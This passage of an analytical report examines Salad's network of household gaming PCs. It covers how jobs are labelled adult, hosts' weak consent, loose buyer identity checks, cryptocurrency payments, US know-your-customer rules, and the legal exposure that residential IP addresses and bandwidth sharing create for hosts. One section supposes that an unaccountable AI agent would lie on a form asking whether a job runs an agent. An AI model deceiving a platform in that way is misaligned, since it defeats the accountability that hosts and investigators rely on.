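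In countries where possessing adult content is illegal, Salad blocks adult jobs and removes the option to allow them. So Salad already accepts that the law in the host's country can matter, even though the buyer may be in another country and Salad deletes the images afterwards. Salad can block only the jobs it has correctly labeled as adult.

Salad says there "might be times" when hosts who opt out of adult jobs earn a little less because demand for those jobs is high. Kotaku reported that they would "likely" earn less, which is a stronger claim than Salad's. Salad has published no figures, and the loss probably depends on how many of the jobs suited to a host's graphics card are image jobs.

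Salad's advice has also discouraged careful choices. In July 2026, its *Enable All Hardware* guide told hosts who wanted to earn the most to turn on every option under "Workload Types", but its introduction mentioned only the processor, graphics card and internet connection. If the adult setting was among those options, as Maiberg's description of the sign-up screen suggests, a host who followed the guide would have agreed to adult jobs while following what looked like hardware advice. The guide was no longer in Salad's menu by December 2026.

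### Who decides that a job is adult

In 2024, nobody seems to have looked at a job before labelling it adult. The Discord moderators said that every job using Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image models, automatically counted as adult, so a shop that used it to draw sofas would have had the same label as a pornography site.

Maiberg suggested that Salad couldn't see the images and labelled them all as a precaution. Salad never confirmed this, but it is plausible, because Salad would have to inspect buyers' private pictures in some way before sorting them, and many buyers would object.

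Salad probably applies the label itself. Its June 2026 terms for buyers don't require them to declare adult jobs, though Salad could still ask about adult content elsewhere, such as when a buyer sets up a job. The terms make buyers solely responsible for their content and allow Salad to monitor that content but don't require it to. Salad has published no account of anyone comparing the label with what a job produces.

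A label based on software can be too narrow as well as too broad. Salad's definition of adult content includes text and video, but the moderators' rule covered only Stable Diffusion. A language model can write explicit stories with the same files it uses to answer customers' questions, so Salad would have to label all language models as adult, label none of them, or rely on what buyers tell it. Buyers can also download another model after a job starts. Opting out probably keeps Stable Diffusion off a host's PC, but it gives less assurance about other software.

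### Why there is no setting for AI agents

A host who is uneasy about autonomous agents has no similar box to untick. Salad could recognise Stable Diffusion from the software in a container, and some people will predictably use an image generator for pornography. An agent is harder to recognise because much of it is ordinary software. The model may be the same one a company uses for customer service, and the part that makes it an agent can be a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for a next step and carries it out.

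That program can also run elsewhere and send requests to the model on the host's card. From the container alone, Salad would see a language model answering requests, just as it would if the customer ran a chatbot.

Salad could add a setting that lets hosts opt out of all language models. This would at least be honest, but hosts who opted out would lose a lot of harmless work. Or Salad could ask buyers whether they were running an agent. Most legitimate companies would have no reason to lie, and their answers would give hosts a choice. The question would do little about an unaccountable agent, though, because the agent, or someone hiding behind it, would be filling in the form and could lie.

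Even a correct label wouldn't address most hosts' concern, since most agents have someone accountable for them. A host who wants to avoid unaccountable agents needs to know whether an identifiable person or organisation is behind a job. That depends on the buyer, so inspecting the software can't establish it.

### Why buyers want secrecy

Buyers have good reasons to keep hosts from reading their jobs. A company that has paid to train a private model could lose exclusive control of it if a single host copied the files, and running 40 replicas puts those files in 40 households. Salad can't vet thousands of hosts as carefully as a data centre vets its staff.

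The buyers' customers have even more to lose. Someone who uploads a recording for transcription has chosen to trust the transcription company, but probably doesn't know that a stranger's gaming PC may process the recording. They would be alarmed if the PC's owner could listen to it.

Potential buyers already doubt whether household machines are secure enough. *Salad Cloud*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rated Salad "Underperforming". One of the critical issues it said Salad had to fix was security attestation, which here probably means independent evidence that its protections work. If Salad let hosts read jobs, it would lose some of these buyers for good, and hosts would lose the income.

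Hosts might also regret being able to see what a job contains. Possessing certain images is a crime in many countries, and a host would have to open such images to check a job for them.

### Why hosts' consent is weak

"AI jobs" covers a wide range of work. A host might gladly let their computer transcribe lectures but refuse to let it make sexual images of a real person. By installing the app and leaving its settings alone, they may agree to both. They can't correct the mistake later because they don't find out which job their computer ran.

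The 2024 default setting made this worse, because a host could agree to adult jobs without noticing. PC Gamer also objected to the rewards, which included vouchers for games popular with children. Young people are among the least likely to read the settings closely.

Salad hosts aren't the only people who provide a service without knowing its purpose. A landlord doesn't read the tenant's letters but normally knows who the tenant is. A phone company isn't supposed to listen to calls, but it has lawyers and staff to deal with complaints. A Salad host doesn't know who the customer is and has no such staff, although the job runs in the host's home and websites see the host's internet address.

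The landlord comparison does show that buyers and hosts care about different information. Buyers need to protect their prompts, output and model files. To give meaningful consent, a host mostly needs to know the general purpose of a job, whether someone is accountable for it, and whether a record exists in case of trouble. A platform could disclose much of this without showing hosts any customer's data.

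### Ways to tell hosts more

The easiest step would be for Salad to add job categories for image generation, language models, transcription, model training and web scraping, and let hosts choose among them. Salad already holds a copy of each container, so it could often check whether the software matches its category. It should keep these categories separate from ones such as "adult", which describe how people use the software, because for those it has to rely more on what the buyer says.

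With finer categories, each host who opts out of one leaves fewer machines for those buyers, and hosts who opt out of several will be idle more often. Salad could reduce confusion by showing how much each category earned on a given card over the past month. Hosts could then see how much they would probably lose by opting out, which they can't learn from Salad's current wording.

If the apps named their buyers, hosts could read about each company and decide whether to run its jobs. Salad could hardly claim that Civitai's name is a secret, since it already appears on Salad's homepage. Other companies have reasons to stay anonymous. If they were named, competitors could learn how much computing they buy, and a dishonest host would know which jobs were worth stealing from.

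For this reason, Salad could make names optional for buyers and let hosts decide whether to accept anonymous jobs. Buyers who stayed anonymous would have fewer machines to choose from, or might have to pay more. Salad could also tell hosts that a job comes from a verified company without naming the company. Both approaches depend on how well Salad checks buyers' identities, because a name that anyone could type into a form might reassure hosts without making them safer.

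Even a host who knew the buyer's correct name wouldn't know everything about a job. Civitai is the buyer, but its users write the prompts. The host would know who should be held responsible for the job, and could get some idea of what it may involve from the buyer's reputation.

A log after each job would be the most useful addition relative to the secrecy lost. Salad already gives hosts an earnings history, and it could add a job number, the start and end times, the category, the amount of data the job sent and whether Salad had verified the buyer. None of this would reveal a prompt or a picture. Most of it should already be in Salad's records, because the company has to bill buyers and pay hosts.

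The job number would matter most when something went wrong. If a website blocked a household, or the internet provider forwarded a complaint about something that happened at 2 a.m., the host could find the job number in the log and ask Salad to identify the buyer, even if the host never learned the name. Complaints can take weeks to arrive, so Salad would have to keep its own record of which buyer each number belonged to for long enough to answer them.

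A list of the websites a job contacted would help more, but it could also expose the buyer's business, for example by showing which companies the buyer was researching. Salad could keep the full list and show hosts only a summary, such as whether the job contacted a few addresses or thousands. It could then release the details in response to a specific complaint.

A log comes too late for a host to refuse the job it describes, but it would let them refuse later ones. A host who saw after a week that most of their income came from image generation could change the setting with a much better idea of what they were agreeing to.

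## Checking how buyers are identified

Salad has assured hosts that a real company is behind every container job, but its published sign-up process doesn't guarantee this. A new buyer gives a company name, but Salad's guides don't mention any check that the company exists. The buyer can then add as little as $5 of credit, in cryptocurrency if they prefer, and start a job.

Most of Salad's business may come from companies it knows well, such as Civitai. But hosts don't learn whose job they've received, so they should judge Salad's checks by what the least-checked buyer goes through.

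### Signing up

A buyer opens an account on Salad's website, creates an organisation (which holds the team, credit and bills), sets up a project inside it and adds a way to pay. Salad's *Create An Account*, a guide from October 2024, advertises access to the network in under five minutes. Buyers can't start a container or send a prompt to a model until they complete the payment step.

According to its June 2026 terms for buyers, Salad collects a name, a company name, an email address and a business address, and asks the buyer to choose a password. Buyers must be at least 18. The terms don't mention an identity document or a company registration number. Salad probably wants the names and addresses so that it can send invoices and contact its customers, and they would help an investigator only if the buyer gave true ones.

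Salad's terms forbid buyers from impersonating anyone or misrepresenting a connection with a company. Salad can close a buyer's account for breaking these terms, but it has to discover the lie first. It may run checks that it doesn't disclose. Online companies commonly use software to look for suspicious combinations of email address, location and payment card, and they keep the details secret so that fraudsters can't adapt.

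Buyers then pay Salad for credit in advance. They can add between $5 and $10,000 at a time through the website, according to Salad's guide *Prepaid Billing*, updated in October 2026. Larger purchases go through the sales team, which is normally the first time a buyer has to deal with a person.

Each organisation also has a quota on the total number of replicas in all its jobs. The quota counts replicas that aren't running, so Salad probably designed it to plan capacity rather than to catch abuse. Salad's *Quotas*, a guide from May 2025, sets a maximum of 500 replicas for any one group of identical containers. Buyers who need a higher quota can ask on the website or by email. The guide doesn't give the quota for a new organisation or the conditions for raising it.

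At the starting price of $0.25 an hour, 500 RTX 5090 cards cost $125 an hour, so a single $10,000 purchase would pay for 80 hours. A buyer whose quota allowed it could rent that many cards without contacting the sales team.

After the payment step, the sign-up guide goes straight to choosing a product. It doesn't mention a review of the buyer or a waiting period before the first job.

### Why Salad used to want a card

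In November 2025, Salad still billed buyers after they had used the machines. Its guide at the time, *Billing & Pricing*, required a valid credit card for most accounts, "primarily" to prevent abuse and to ensure that Salad could collect payment at the end of the month. Salad didn't define abuse. The term may have covered harming other people as well as not paying, but the other measures in the guide all dealt with payment.

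When a buyer added a card, Salad usually asked the bank to set aside $10 and then cancelled the request. This showed that the bank would approve a charge, but not that the buyer owned the card.

Salad also charged the card each time the bill reached $200, which it described as a way to limit fraud. If someone pays with a stolen card, the real owner can dispute the charge, and Salad may lose the money after hosts' machines have already done the work. Charging every $200 limited how much a fraudster could run up before a payment failed. Salad could drop this requirement for large customers with a good record.

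By June 2026, Salad had moved to payment in advance, which also prevents buyers from running up large unpaid bills. But the card had linked the buyer to a bank that knew its customer, and Salad no longer needs that link to get paid.

### Paying in cryptocurrency

Buyers can now pay in USDT or USDC, which are both pegged to the dollar, or in RENDER, whose price varies. All three payments run on Solana, a public blockchain. The buyer chooses an amount, enters a billing address, connects a wallet (software that controls the coins) and approves the payment. Salad uses the billing address to calculate tax.

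New organisations can pay in cryptocurrency from the start, so a buyer never has to give Salad a card. Salad's billing guide covers the whole payment process, including which wallets work, and mentions no identity check. Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency company that handles the payments, may screen wallets against sanctions lists, but Salad doesn't say that it receives payers' names from Coinbase.

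Cryptocurrency also removes one of Salad's reasons to be careful about its buyers. Nobody can reverse a settled payment, so Salad doesn't face the disputed charges that come with stolen cards. The one disadvantage for buyers who pay this way is that automatic top-ups require a card.

A wallet isn't completely anonymous. Anyone can see payments on Solana, and an investigator could follow the coins back to an exchange, which will often have checked its customer's identity. Tracing the coins may take a long time, and they may have passed through other wallets on the way.

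US regulators have proposed making the companies that issue dollar-pegged coins identify their customers. The proposal concentrates on people who deal directly with the issuer, such as those who buy new coins from it. Jian (2026), of the company Inherence, called this a "primary-market focus" in a comment letter to the Federal Reserve. Someone who received USDC from another person and spent it at Salad would probably not have to identify themselves to the issuer.

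Salad accepts RENDER because it is joining the Render Network, a token-based network. Salad's chief executive, Miles, set out three stages in a 2026 blog post, *RNP-023 Approved*. Hosts would first be able to receive rewards in RENDER, then buyers could pay in it, and finally all of Salad's transactions would run through it. Miles also expects to offer better prices to customers who pay in RENDER. A discount would encourage buyers to use the payment method that reveals less about them to Salad, though his stated aim is to reduce costs, and there is no sign that Salad wants to attract buyers with something to hide.

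The final stage doesn't have to end card payments. Salad could charge a card and buy the RENDER itself. Miles also describes the new option as an addition to the existing ones. If Salad keeps cards, it could still ask new buyers to pay for their first purchase by card.

### What buyers agree to

The June terms forbid buyers to use Salad for anything unlawful, such as child sexual abuse material or human trafficking. They also prohibit harassing or harming other people and using someone else's account without permission. Salad can investigate violations, cooperate with the police, and close an account at any time, with or without a reason.

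Salad can close an account without knowing who the buyer is, but most of its other remedies depend on knowing. For example, buyers agree to cover Salad's costs if a third party makes a claim over something the buyer did. A host might bring such a claim if a job damaged their PC, and Salad could pass the cost on only to a buyer it could find.

The terms also bar buyers from reselling the service or making it available to third parties. If a buyer resold it, Salad would know the reseller but not the person who ran the job. Salad can't apply the rule strictly to everyone, since Civitai's users generate their images on Salad's cards. Civitai may have a separate contract, which would override the standard terms wherever they conflict.

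Another rule forbids "any automated use of the Site", which, read literally, would bar an AI agent from ordering jobs through the website. But Salad's own guides include instructions for AI agents, so the company evidently doesn't object to agents as such.

Salad may have updated these terms in September 2026 partly to cover a new way to pay. The June version names only one payment company, Stripe, and by late October buyers could also pay through Coinbase. Salad may have changed other rules at the same time, so the September version is the better starting point for a host or buyer in a dispute.

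### What each kind of check would tell an investigator

If an internet provider forwards a complaint to a host and Salad traces it to a buyer's account, what happens next depends on what Salad knows about that buyer.

| What the platform has | What an investigator could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An email address | Which email company to ask for login records | It may be under any name |
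| A name and address typed into a form | Whom to look for first | They may be invented, or belong to someone else |
| A cryptocurrency wallet | Where the coins came from, and perhaps which exchange knows the owner | The trail may end at another unnamed wallet |
| A card that a bank has approved | Which bank to ask for the cardholder's name | The card may be stolen |
| An identity document matched to the buyer's face | A named person | The document may be forged, or the person may be acting for someone else |
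| A verified company and the people who own it | An organisation that a court can reach, and who controls it | The company's own users may still be unknown |

Under its published process, Salad asks some buyers only for a card and others only for a wallet. Neither is a know-your-customer check by Salad itself. When a buyer uses a card, Salad relies on the bank having done that check, and an investigator normally needs a legal order to get the buyer's name. Buyers who use a wallet may not have been checked by any institution.

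Salad probably knows its larger customers much better. A company that negotiates a discount has to talk to the sales team, and may sign a contract and get an account manager. This may not involve a formal identity check, but someone who has dealt with a customer for months would probably notice if the company didn't exist.

### How other services compare

Other companies also publish more about what they collect than about what they verify. io.net's *Overview* lists the payment options for its token-based network. Runpod, a cloud company that rents out graphics cards, lists the personal details it may collect in its privacy policy. SF Compute, a marketplace for computing power, describes how to open an account in its terms. Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which is typical of the largest cloud companies, sets rules on what customers may do.

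| Service | Published requirement | What it means for identification |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Name, company, email and address; payment by card or in three cryptocurrencies | Salad may have only typed details and a wallet |
| io.net | Card payments carry a 5% fee; USDC and io.net's own coin carry none | The payment method linked to a bank costs more |
| Runpod | May collect name, company, job title, email, phone number and addresses | A phone number is an extra lead if Runpod confirms it |
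| SF Compute | An application, then an onboarding process | The company can turn a buyer away before the first job |
| Google Cloud | Customers must not let their own users break its rules | The customer is responsible for its users, whoever they are |

SF Compute's approach is the most promising of these for identifying buyers, but its value depends on the onboarding process. A call and a check of the company's registration would help a lot, while a form that software approves automatically would help little.

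The fee makes paying by card more expensive on io.net. This is a normal business decision, since card companies charge for their services. But the fee and Salad's planned discount for RENDER both favor other payment methods, and both companies have a financial reason to steer buyers away from cards, the payment method that best identifies them.

Hosts on Vast.ai have even more reason to ask about buyers, because a malicious buyer would have one less barrier to get through without a virtual machine around the container.

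### The US proposal of January 2024

No US law specifically requires Salad to verify every buyer's identity. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have set a similar requirement for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the industry's name for renting out computers, storage and networks over the internet.

The proposal would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme to verify who their foreign customers were, according to a January 2024 statement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. It would also have let Commerce restrict certain foreign actors' access to US services.

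Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a law firm's summary, traces the proposal to two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on foreign cyberattacks and one from October 2023 on AI safety. Commerce focused on foreign customers because hackers abroad were renting American servers to attack American targets. According to the 2021 order, such attackers could switch to other servers and destroy evidence before US officials obtained records through legal process. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said the proposal put these attackers "on notice".

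Resellers mattered for a similar reason. A US provider that sells computing in bulk to a company abroad may know who that company is but not who its customers are. If the rule had covered only direct sales, buyers could have avoided the check by going through a reseller.

The proposal would also have required providers to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this duty would have applied even if a provider knew only that such a transaction was highly probable, or had deliberately avoided finding out.

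The identification rule would probably have applied to Salad's Container Engine, because Salad is a US company and the 2021 order defined IaaS as a service on which customers can run software that isn't predefined. The AI Gateway, which only accepts prompts, fits that definition less well. The rule had no minimum size, so Salad would have had to check even a foreign buyer renting one gaming card. It would also have had to question American buyers to find out which buyers were foreign.

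Commerce has not put the proposal into force. In May 2026, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting rule. The revocation didn't affect the 2021 order, which was the main basis for the identification programme.

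### The US rule of November 2026

A newer rule does require some companies to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around US limits on chip exports by renting the chips in another country.

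For years, export controls had not covered rented computing power. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a foreign data centre.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must look into who owns and controls their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

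The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An RTX 4090 scores roughly 5,300, so it would take about 2,300 of these cards to reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work over a network.

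Salad's software does much the same with hosts' PCs, but thousands of homes are unlikely to count as linked data centres. The rule is also about overseas facilities, so it has little effect on hosts in the United States. It probably doesn't cover Salad unless a very large buyer from one of the listed countries signs up. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and a platform that runs jobs on household PCs would have good reason to ask whether the rule applies to it.

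Even if the rule applied to Salad, it would do little about a buyer who rents ten graphics cards under a false name, because it targets large companies whose ownership is on record.

Salad also has to follow US sanctions law, which bans business with people and companies on government lists. It can compare a buyer's name or wallet with those lists, which catches listed buyers who use their own names or wallets the government already knows about. But sanctions law doesn't set out a general procedure for verifying everyone else.

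The EU has no equivalent of the 2024 proposal. Its AI Act mainly regulates those who develop or use AI systems, and it doesn't require companies that only rent out computing power to identify their customers. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires companies to verify registration details for internet domain names, so EU law can require a stricter check on someone registering a web address than on someone renting computing power.

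### The case for checking buyers

Identity checks are most useful after something has gone wrong. If Salad can name the person or company behind a job, a host who faces a complaint can identify the customer responsible, and a victim has someone to sue. Without a name, the host's home internet address may be the best lead anyone has.

Checks also make it harder for a banned buyer to return under another email address. Salad already expects some people to use several accounts. Its June terms allowed it to revoke credit from anyone who used multiple accounts or organisations to abuse its promotional offers.

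Researchers who favour these checks are usually thinking of much larger buyers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies verify customers and their "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control a company, which would make it harder to hide behind a company that exists only on paper. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which could use the scheme to enforce other rules on AI. But the duty would apply only to services with enough AI chips to exceed a threshold.

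*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers log what each verified customer did and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they haven't verified. Regulators would inspect the logs. The paper names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of such providers, and bases the idea on identity checks in banking, which it describes as a success. That is generous, since criminals still launder a great deal of money through banks that check their customers. Banking is better evidence that identity checks help investigators trace people than that they prevent crime.

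*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes limiting oversight to the development and use of the most advanced AI models, whereas the 2024 US proposal covered all rented computing. The narrower scope would spare small customers and focus on the models that worry governments most. It would also leave out nearly everyone who rents gaming cards, so it wouldn't address concerns about anonymous buyers on household PCs, including any unaccountable agent.

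### Objections to identity checks

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American businesses, opposed the Commerce Department's proposal. It called know-your-customer rules costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and encourage companies to detect and stop abuse instead.

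The complaint about cost is fair for very small purchases. If checking an identity document cost $2, it would take 40% of a $5 payment but only 0.02% of a $10,000 one. A student who wanted to try one graphics card for an afternoon might also give up when asked for a passport.

Salad could therefore match the check to the size of the order. A new buyer might need only a payment card to rent a few machines. Salad could ask for an identity document when a buyer wants a higher quota, and verify the company and its owners before renting out hundreds of graphics cards. Buyers already have to request a higher quota, so this would add a step to an existing process. But a single graphics card is enough to make an illegal image, so Salad would still have to rely on other ways of catching abuse in small orders.

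The Chamber is also right that a check at sign-up can't detect a harmful job, but the check is useful once a job has been detected. A platform that detects abuse can stop the job and close the account, and if it knows who the buyer is, it can also give the police a name.

Privacy is a harder problem. A platform that keeps copies of passports becomes a target for thieves, and some honest buyers, perhaps including researchers who study an authoritarian government, have good reasons not to give their names. Salad could reduce the risk by having a specialist company do the check and return only the result. Jian recommends something similar for dollar-pegged coins, where an issuer could rely on a check that another regulated company has already done and keep a digital record as proof. A compute platform could likewise accept confirmation from a buyer's bank or exchange, as long as that institution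 would release the name under a court order.

Criminals can also use false or stolen documents, or pay someone else to sign up on their behalf. This weakens identity checks but doesn't make them useless, because forged documents take money and effort to obtain, and a person who signs up for someone else takes a risk. A dishonest buyer would also have to repeat the process after every ban.

If Salad alone asked for identity documents, some buyers would go elsewhere, possibly including honest ones, because its main attraction is a low price and its competitors can offer the same kinds of card. A law that covered all US providers would remove much of this disadvantage at home, but services abroad could still take the business, and a token-based network may have no single company for a regulator to hold responsible. An identity rule for platforms can make it harder to rent hundreds of other people's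 machines without giving a name, but it would not affect a person who runs the same model on their own gaming PC.

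## Checking whose internet address the job uses

A job on Salad uses the host's home internet connection, so websites receive the household's address, not the buyer's. Anyone who traces a harmful request will therefore find the host before the buyer.

A residential IP address is the number that identifies a household's internet connection, and the devices in a home normally share one. Websites can look up which company an address belongs to. They tend to trust home internet providers' addresses more than data centres', because a lot of automated traffic comes from rented servers.

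Salad presents the use of household internet addresses as an advantage to buyers. According to its networking guide, websites are less likely to block a job's requests or treat them as suspicious, which makes the service useful for market research and web scraping (collecting data from websites with software). Browserless, which rents out web browsers for automated tasks, charges three times as much per megabyte for traffic through residential addresses as for traffic through data centres. Buyers who rent a graphics card on Salad also get the use of the household's address, and the guide mentions no extra charge for it.

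### What a website and an investigator would see

Suppose a host leaves their PC on overnight, and a job starts trying stolen passwords on an online shop's login page. The shop's log records the time, the household's IP address and the page requested, but nothing that identifies Salad or the buyer. The shop blocks the address, and the next morning nobody in the home can log in to their account there.

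The shop can also complain to the internet provider, which looks up the customer who had the address at 2:14 and forwards the complaint to them. If the police investigate, they can use a legal order to get the subscriber's name and street address. The subscriber is whoever pays the internet bill, so it may be the host's parent or flatmate, who may never have heard of Salad.

The host could show that the Salad app was installed and that they were paid for a container job that night. This would support their account, but it wouldn't prove that the job contacted the shop, because Salad deletes the job's files when it ends. Salad's own records would be the best evidence. Every machine has a unique Salad ID, and Salad bills buyers by the second, so it should be able to work out whose container was running on the host's machine at 2:14. But if the buyer gave a false name and paid from a cryptocurrency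 wallet, the police may still have no suspect outside the household.

Websites have few ways to notice that a request isn't from the household. *Residential Proxy Detection*, by Barnes and Vezich Tamayo, explains a method that looks for proxies, which are computers that pass on traffic for someone else, by comparing how long two steps of a connection take. The website makes the basic connection with the proxy but sets up encryption with the more distant device behind it, so the second step takes longer. This can reveal traffic that a household PC is relaying, but it wouldn't normally reveal a container job, because the buyer's program runs on the household PC itself and there is no second device.

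Blocking every suspicious household isn't a good solution either. *The Light Is Blinking Red*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that blocking residential addresses will almost certainly affect real users. Websites therefore have a reason to tolerate some odd traffic from homes, which partly explains why both honest scrapers and criminals value these addresses.

### Container jobs and bandwidth sharing

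Salad also sells the use of hosts' internet addresses directly, in a separate product it calls bandwidth sharing. Hosts can easily confuse this with running AI jobs, because both send strangers' traffic through their home connection.

| | Container job | Bandwidth sharing |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays for | A graphics card or processor; the address comes with it | The household's address and connection |
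| Where the customer's software runs | On the host's PC | Elsewhere; the host's PC only relays traffic |
| Published limits on destinations | None in the networking guide | Approved streaming services and test sites |
| Whether traffic passes through Salad's servers | The guide describes no such step | Yes, in the version Salad runs |
| How a customer starts | Online, with as little as $5 | Through an account manager |

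A host who turns off bandwidth sharing but accepts container jobs still lets buyers use the household's internet address. Putting the PC on a guest network protects other devices in the home, but it doesn't prevent this because the guest network normally has the same public address.

The table also shows that Salad has less control over container jobs, its more flexible product. When traffic passes through a server between the customer and the household, Salad can check or block destinations there. Container jobs appear to connect to websites directly, so Salad would need to do this on the host's PC.

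### How bandwidth sharing works

The customers are mostly companies that run virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends a person's traffic through another computer, so websites see that computer's address. Someone in France might use one to watch a series that Netflix offers only in the United States. The request goes from the viewer to the VPN company, to a Salad server, and then to an American host's PC, which contacts Netflix. The video returns by the same route.

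According to Salad's *FAQs*, the company asks a new customer which country they need and how much traffic they expect. It then sets up a server for that customer alone and picks household PCs by their speed, how often websites have blocked them, and the quality of their IP addresses. Salad's *Quickstart* recommends a separate session ID for each of the customer's users. Salad ties each session to one household, though several sessions can share a household at the same time.

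An undated sales sheet from Salad advertises 53,052 PCs online over 24 hours, including 12,050 in the United States. It lists an average risk score of 19 out of 100 for their internet addresses, and 6 for the American ones. The scores come from IPQualityScore, a company that rates how risky an address looks, and lower is better. Customers are therefore paying for addresses with a clean reputation, which households built up through ordinary internet use.

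If a streaming service blocks one of these addresses, the customer can ask for a "fresh node", according to Salad's *Node Removals*. The customer then moves to another household's computer, but the first household's address is still blocked. Salad asks customers for a reason for each removal and could pass it on to the host, but the guide doesn't mention doing so.

Salad's guide for hosts, *What is bandwidth sharing?*, describes the PC as relaying video "for premium streaming platforms". Salad's documents for buyers show that the customers are VPN companies and that the streaming services often don't want this traffic. Salad's *Destination Health Checks* describes an optional paid feature for services that are "particularly aggressive" about blocking residential addresses. A host who reads only the guide might reasonably believe that streaming companies such as Netflix or Hulu are the customers,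 or that they approve of the arrangement.

The same guide lists two risks for hosts and calls both uncommon. The extra traffic may exceed a monthly data limit, or a streaming service may restrict the household to its global library for a day or two. The guide doesn't mention complaints to the internet provider or questions from the police. The two listed risks may be the main ones if all the traffic really is video, so a host's risk depends heavily on which destinations are permitted.

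### Whether the traffic is only streaming

Salad told hosts in its guide to job preferences that bandwidth sharing was "exclusively mainstream services like Netflix or Hulu". Several of its documents for customers support this. In *Approved Domains* (September 2024), Salad tells customers to send only traffic for approved streaming providers or for a few sites used in testing. The examples in its guide to health checks use short names that evidently stand for Netflix and the BBC.

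Other documents describe a broader product. Salad's *Introduction* to the service offers it to VPN operators "or other customers who need distributed residential IP infrastructure". In October 2026, Salad's *SGS API* explained how customers could test households against any "new site" and then send that site's traffic to the households that passed. Only some customers can use this feature. The guide doesn't mention streaming, though the new site could be a streaming service.

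It is also unclear how Salad enforces its list of approved sites. The 2024 page makes customers responsible for following it and doesn't mention a block on other destinations. The sales sheet says customers can "whitelist" (permit) new domains through software, so Salad's servers probably could refuse all others. But if customers can add domains without Salad's approval, the list offers hosts little protection. The sheet also says customers can run the gateway on their own servers, which could leave Salad with less control over the traffic.

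Most of the traffic is probably video, since Salad built so much of the product around it, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is "exclusively" video. Salad could support that claim by publishing the approved list and confirming that its servers block everything else.

Even with a strict list, the final user would be hard to identify. An investigator would have to go from the household to Salad, and Salad could only name the VPN company. Only the VPN company knows who the viewer is, and the investigator might learn nothing further from it, because many VPN companies advertise that they keep no records of what their users do.

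Bandwidth-sharing networks that don't tightly limit destinations can be used for phishing and scams. *The Hidden Risks of Bandwidth Sharing* (Coppock, 2026) reports that software has blocked millions of such attempts traced to these networks. It also cites a survey in which 29% of US consumers said they had installed an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth. Brundage, who researches proxy services, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that nearly all the lesser-known services now resell one another's bandwidth. A host may therefore trust the company behind an app without knowing which other companies sell access to their home internet connection.

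Researchers at the security company Silent Push enrolled their own device to find out where its bandwidth went. Their report, *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*, describes how one company recruited the hosts and another resold their bandwidth for up to 27 times what the hosts were paid. There is no evidence that Salad resells bandwidth like this or takes a similar share. But outsiders can test a claim about traffic by enrolling a device, and Qurium's *The Uncomfortable Truth Behind Ethical Web Scraping* accompanies a public set of 10 million requests that consumer devices made for proxy companies. A similar record from Salad hosts would be better evidence than Salad's promises to hosts or its sales material.

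### The complaints from 2025

A website that collects material from elsewhere says Salad hosts complained in 2025 about abuse notices and legal threats. No original post, copy of a notice or reply from Salad is available to confirm the complaints, so they are weak evidence that Salad's customers caused legal trouble for hosts, or of how often this happens.

The complaints are plausible, because container jobs can contact any website and Salad has warned hosts that scraping may get a household blocked. But an internet provider can send an abuse notice for many other reasons, such as an illegal film download by someone else in the home or malware on another device.

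Such a complaint would be much easier to check if the host published the notice with personal details removed. The exact time and time zone matter most, because Salad could compare them with its records for that machine. The host would also need to say whether bandwidth sharing was on. If it was off and a container job was running, the problem would lie with container jobs, the less restricted product. If only bandwidth sharing was active and the notice concerned something other than video, the notice would contradict what Salad tells hosts.

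### What a host could lose

The most likely harm is a blocked or restricted account. This can affect everyone in the household, including people who never agreed to host jobs. Salad tells hosts that streaming restrictions don't last because residential addresses "rotate often". How long they last depends on the internet provider, since some homes keep the same address for months. When an address changes, the next household to receive it may inherit the block.

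Hosts may also be breaking their contract with their internet provider. Many home contracts forbid customers to resell the connection or let people outside the household use it. Bandwidth sharing comes very close to resale, because the host is paid for the data that strangers transfer. Container jobs are less clear, since the host is mainly selling the use of a graphics card, but a provider could still object to the traffic. Salad's permission doesn't help, because Salad isn't a party to the contract. The provider can warn the host or cut off the connection.

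A police inquiry is much less likely but could do far more damage. Officers investigating serious crimes may seize every computer in a home before they know who was responsible. Subscribers aren't automatically guilty of what someone else did over their connection. In the 2018 copyright case Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales, a US federal appeals court ruled that being the registered subscriber was not enough by itself to support a claim of infringement. That principle may help a host in court, but the host could still be investigated and have to pay for a lawyer.

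The contracts give the host less protection than they give Salad. Buyers agree to cover Salad's costs from claims over their jobs, but a host can't assume this includes their own legal bills. With bandwidth sharing, the person who caused the harm may have a contract only with the VPN company, not with Salad or the host.

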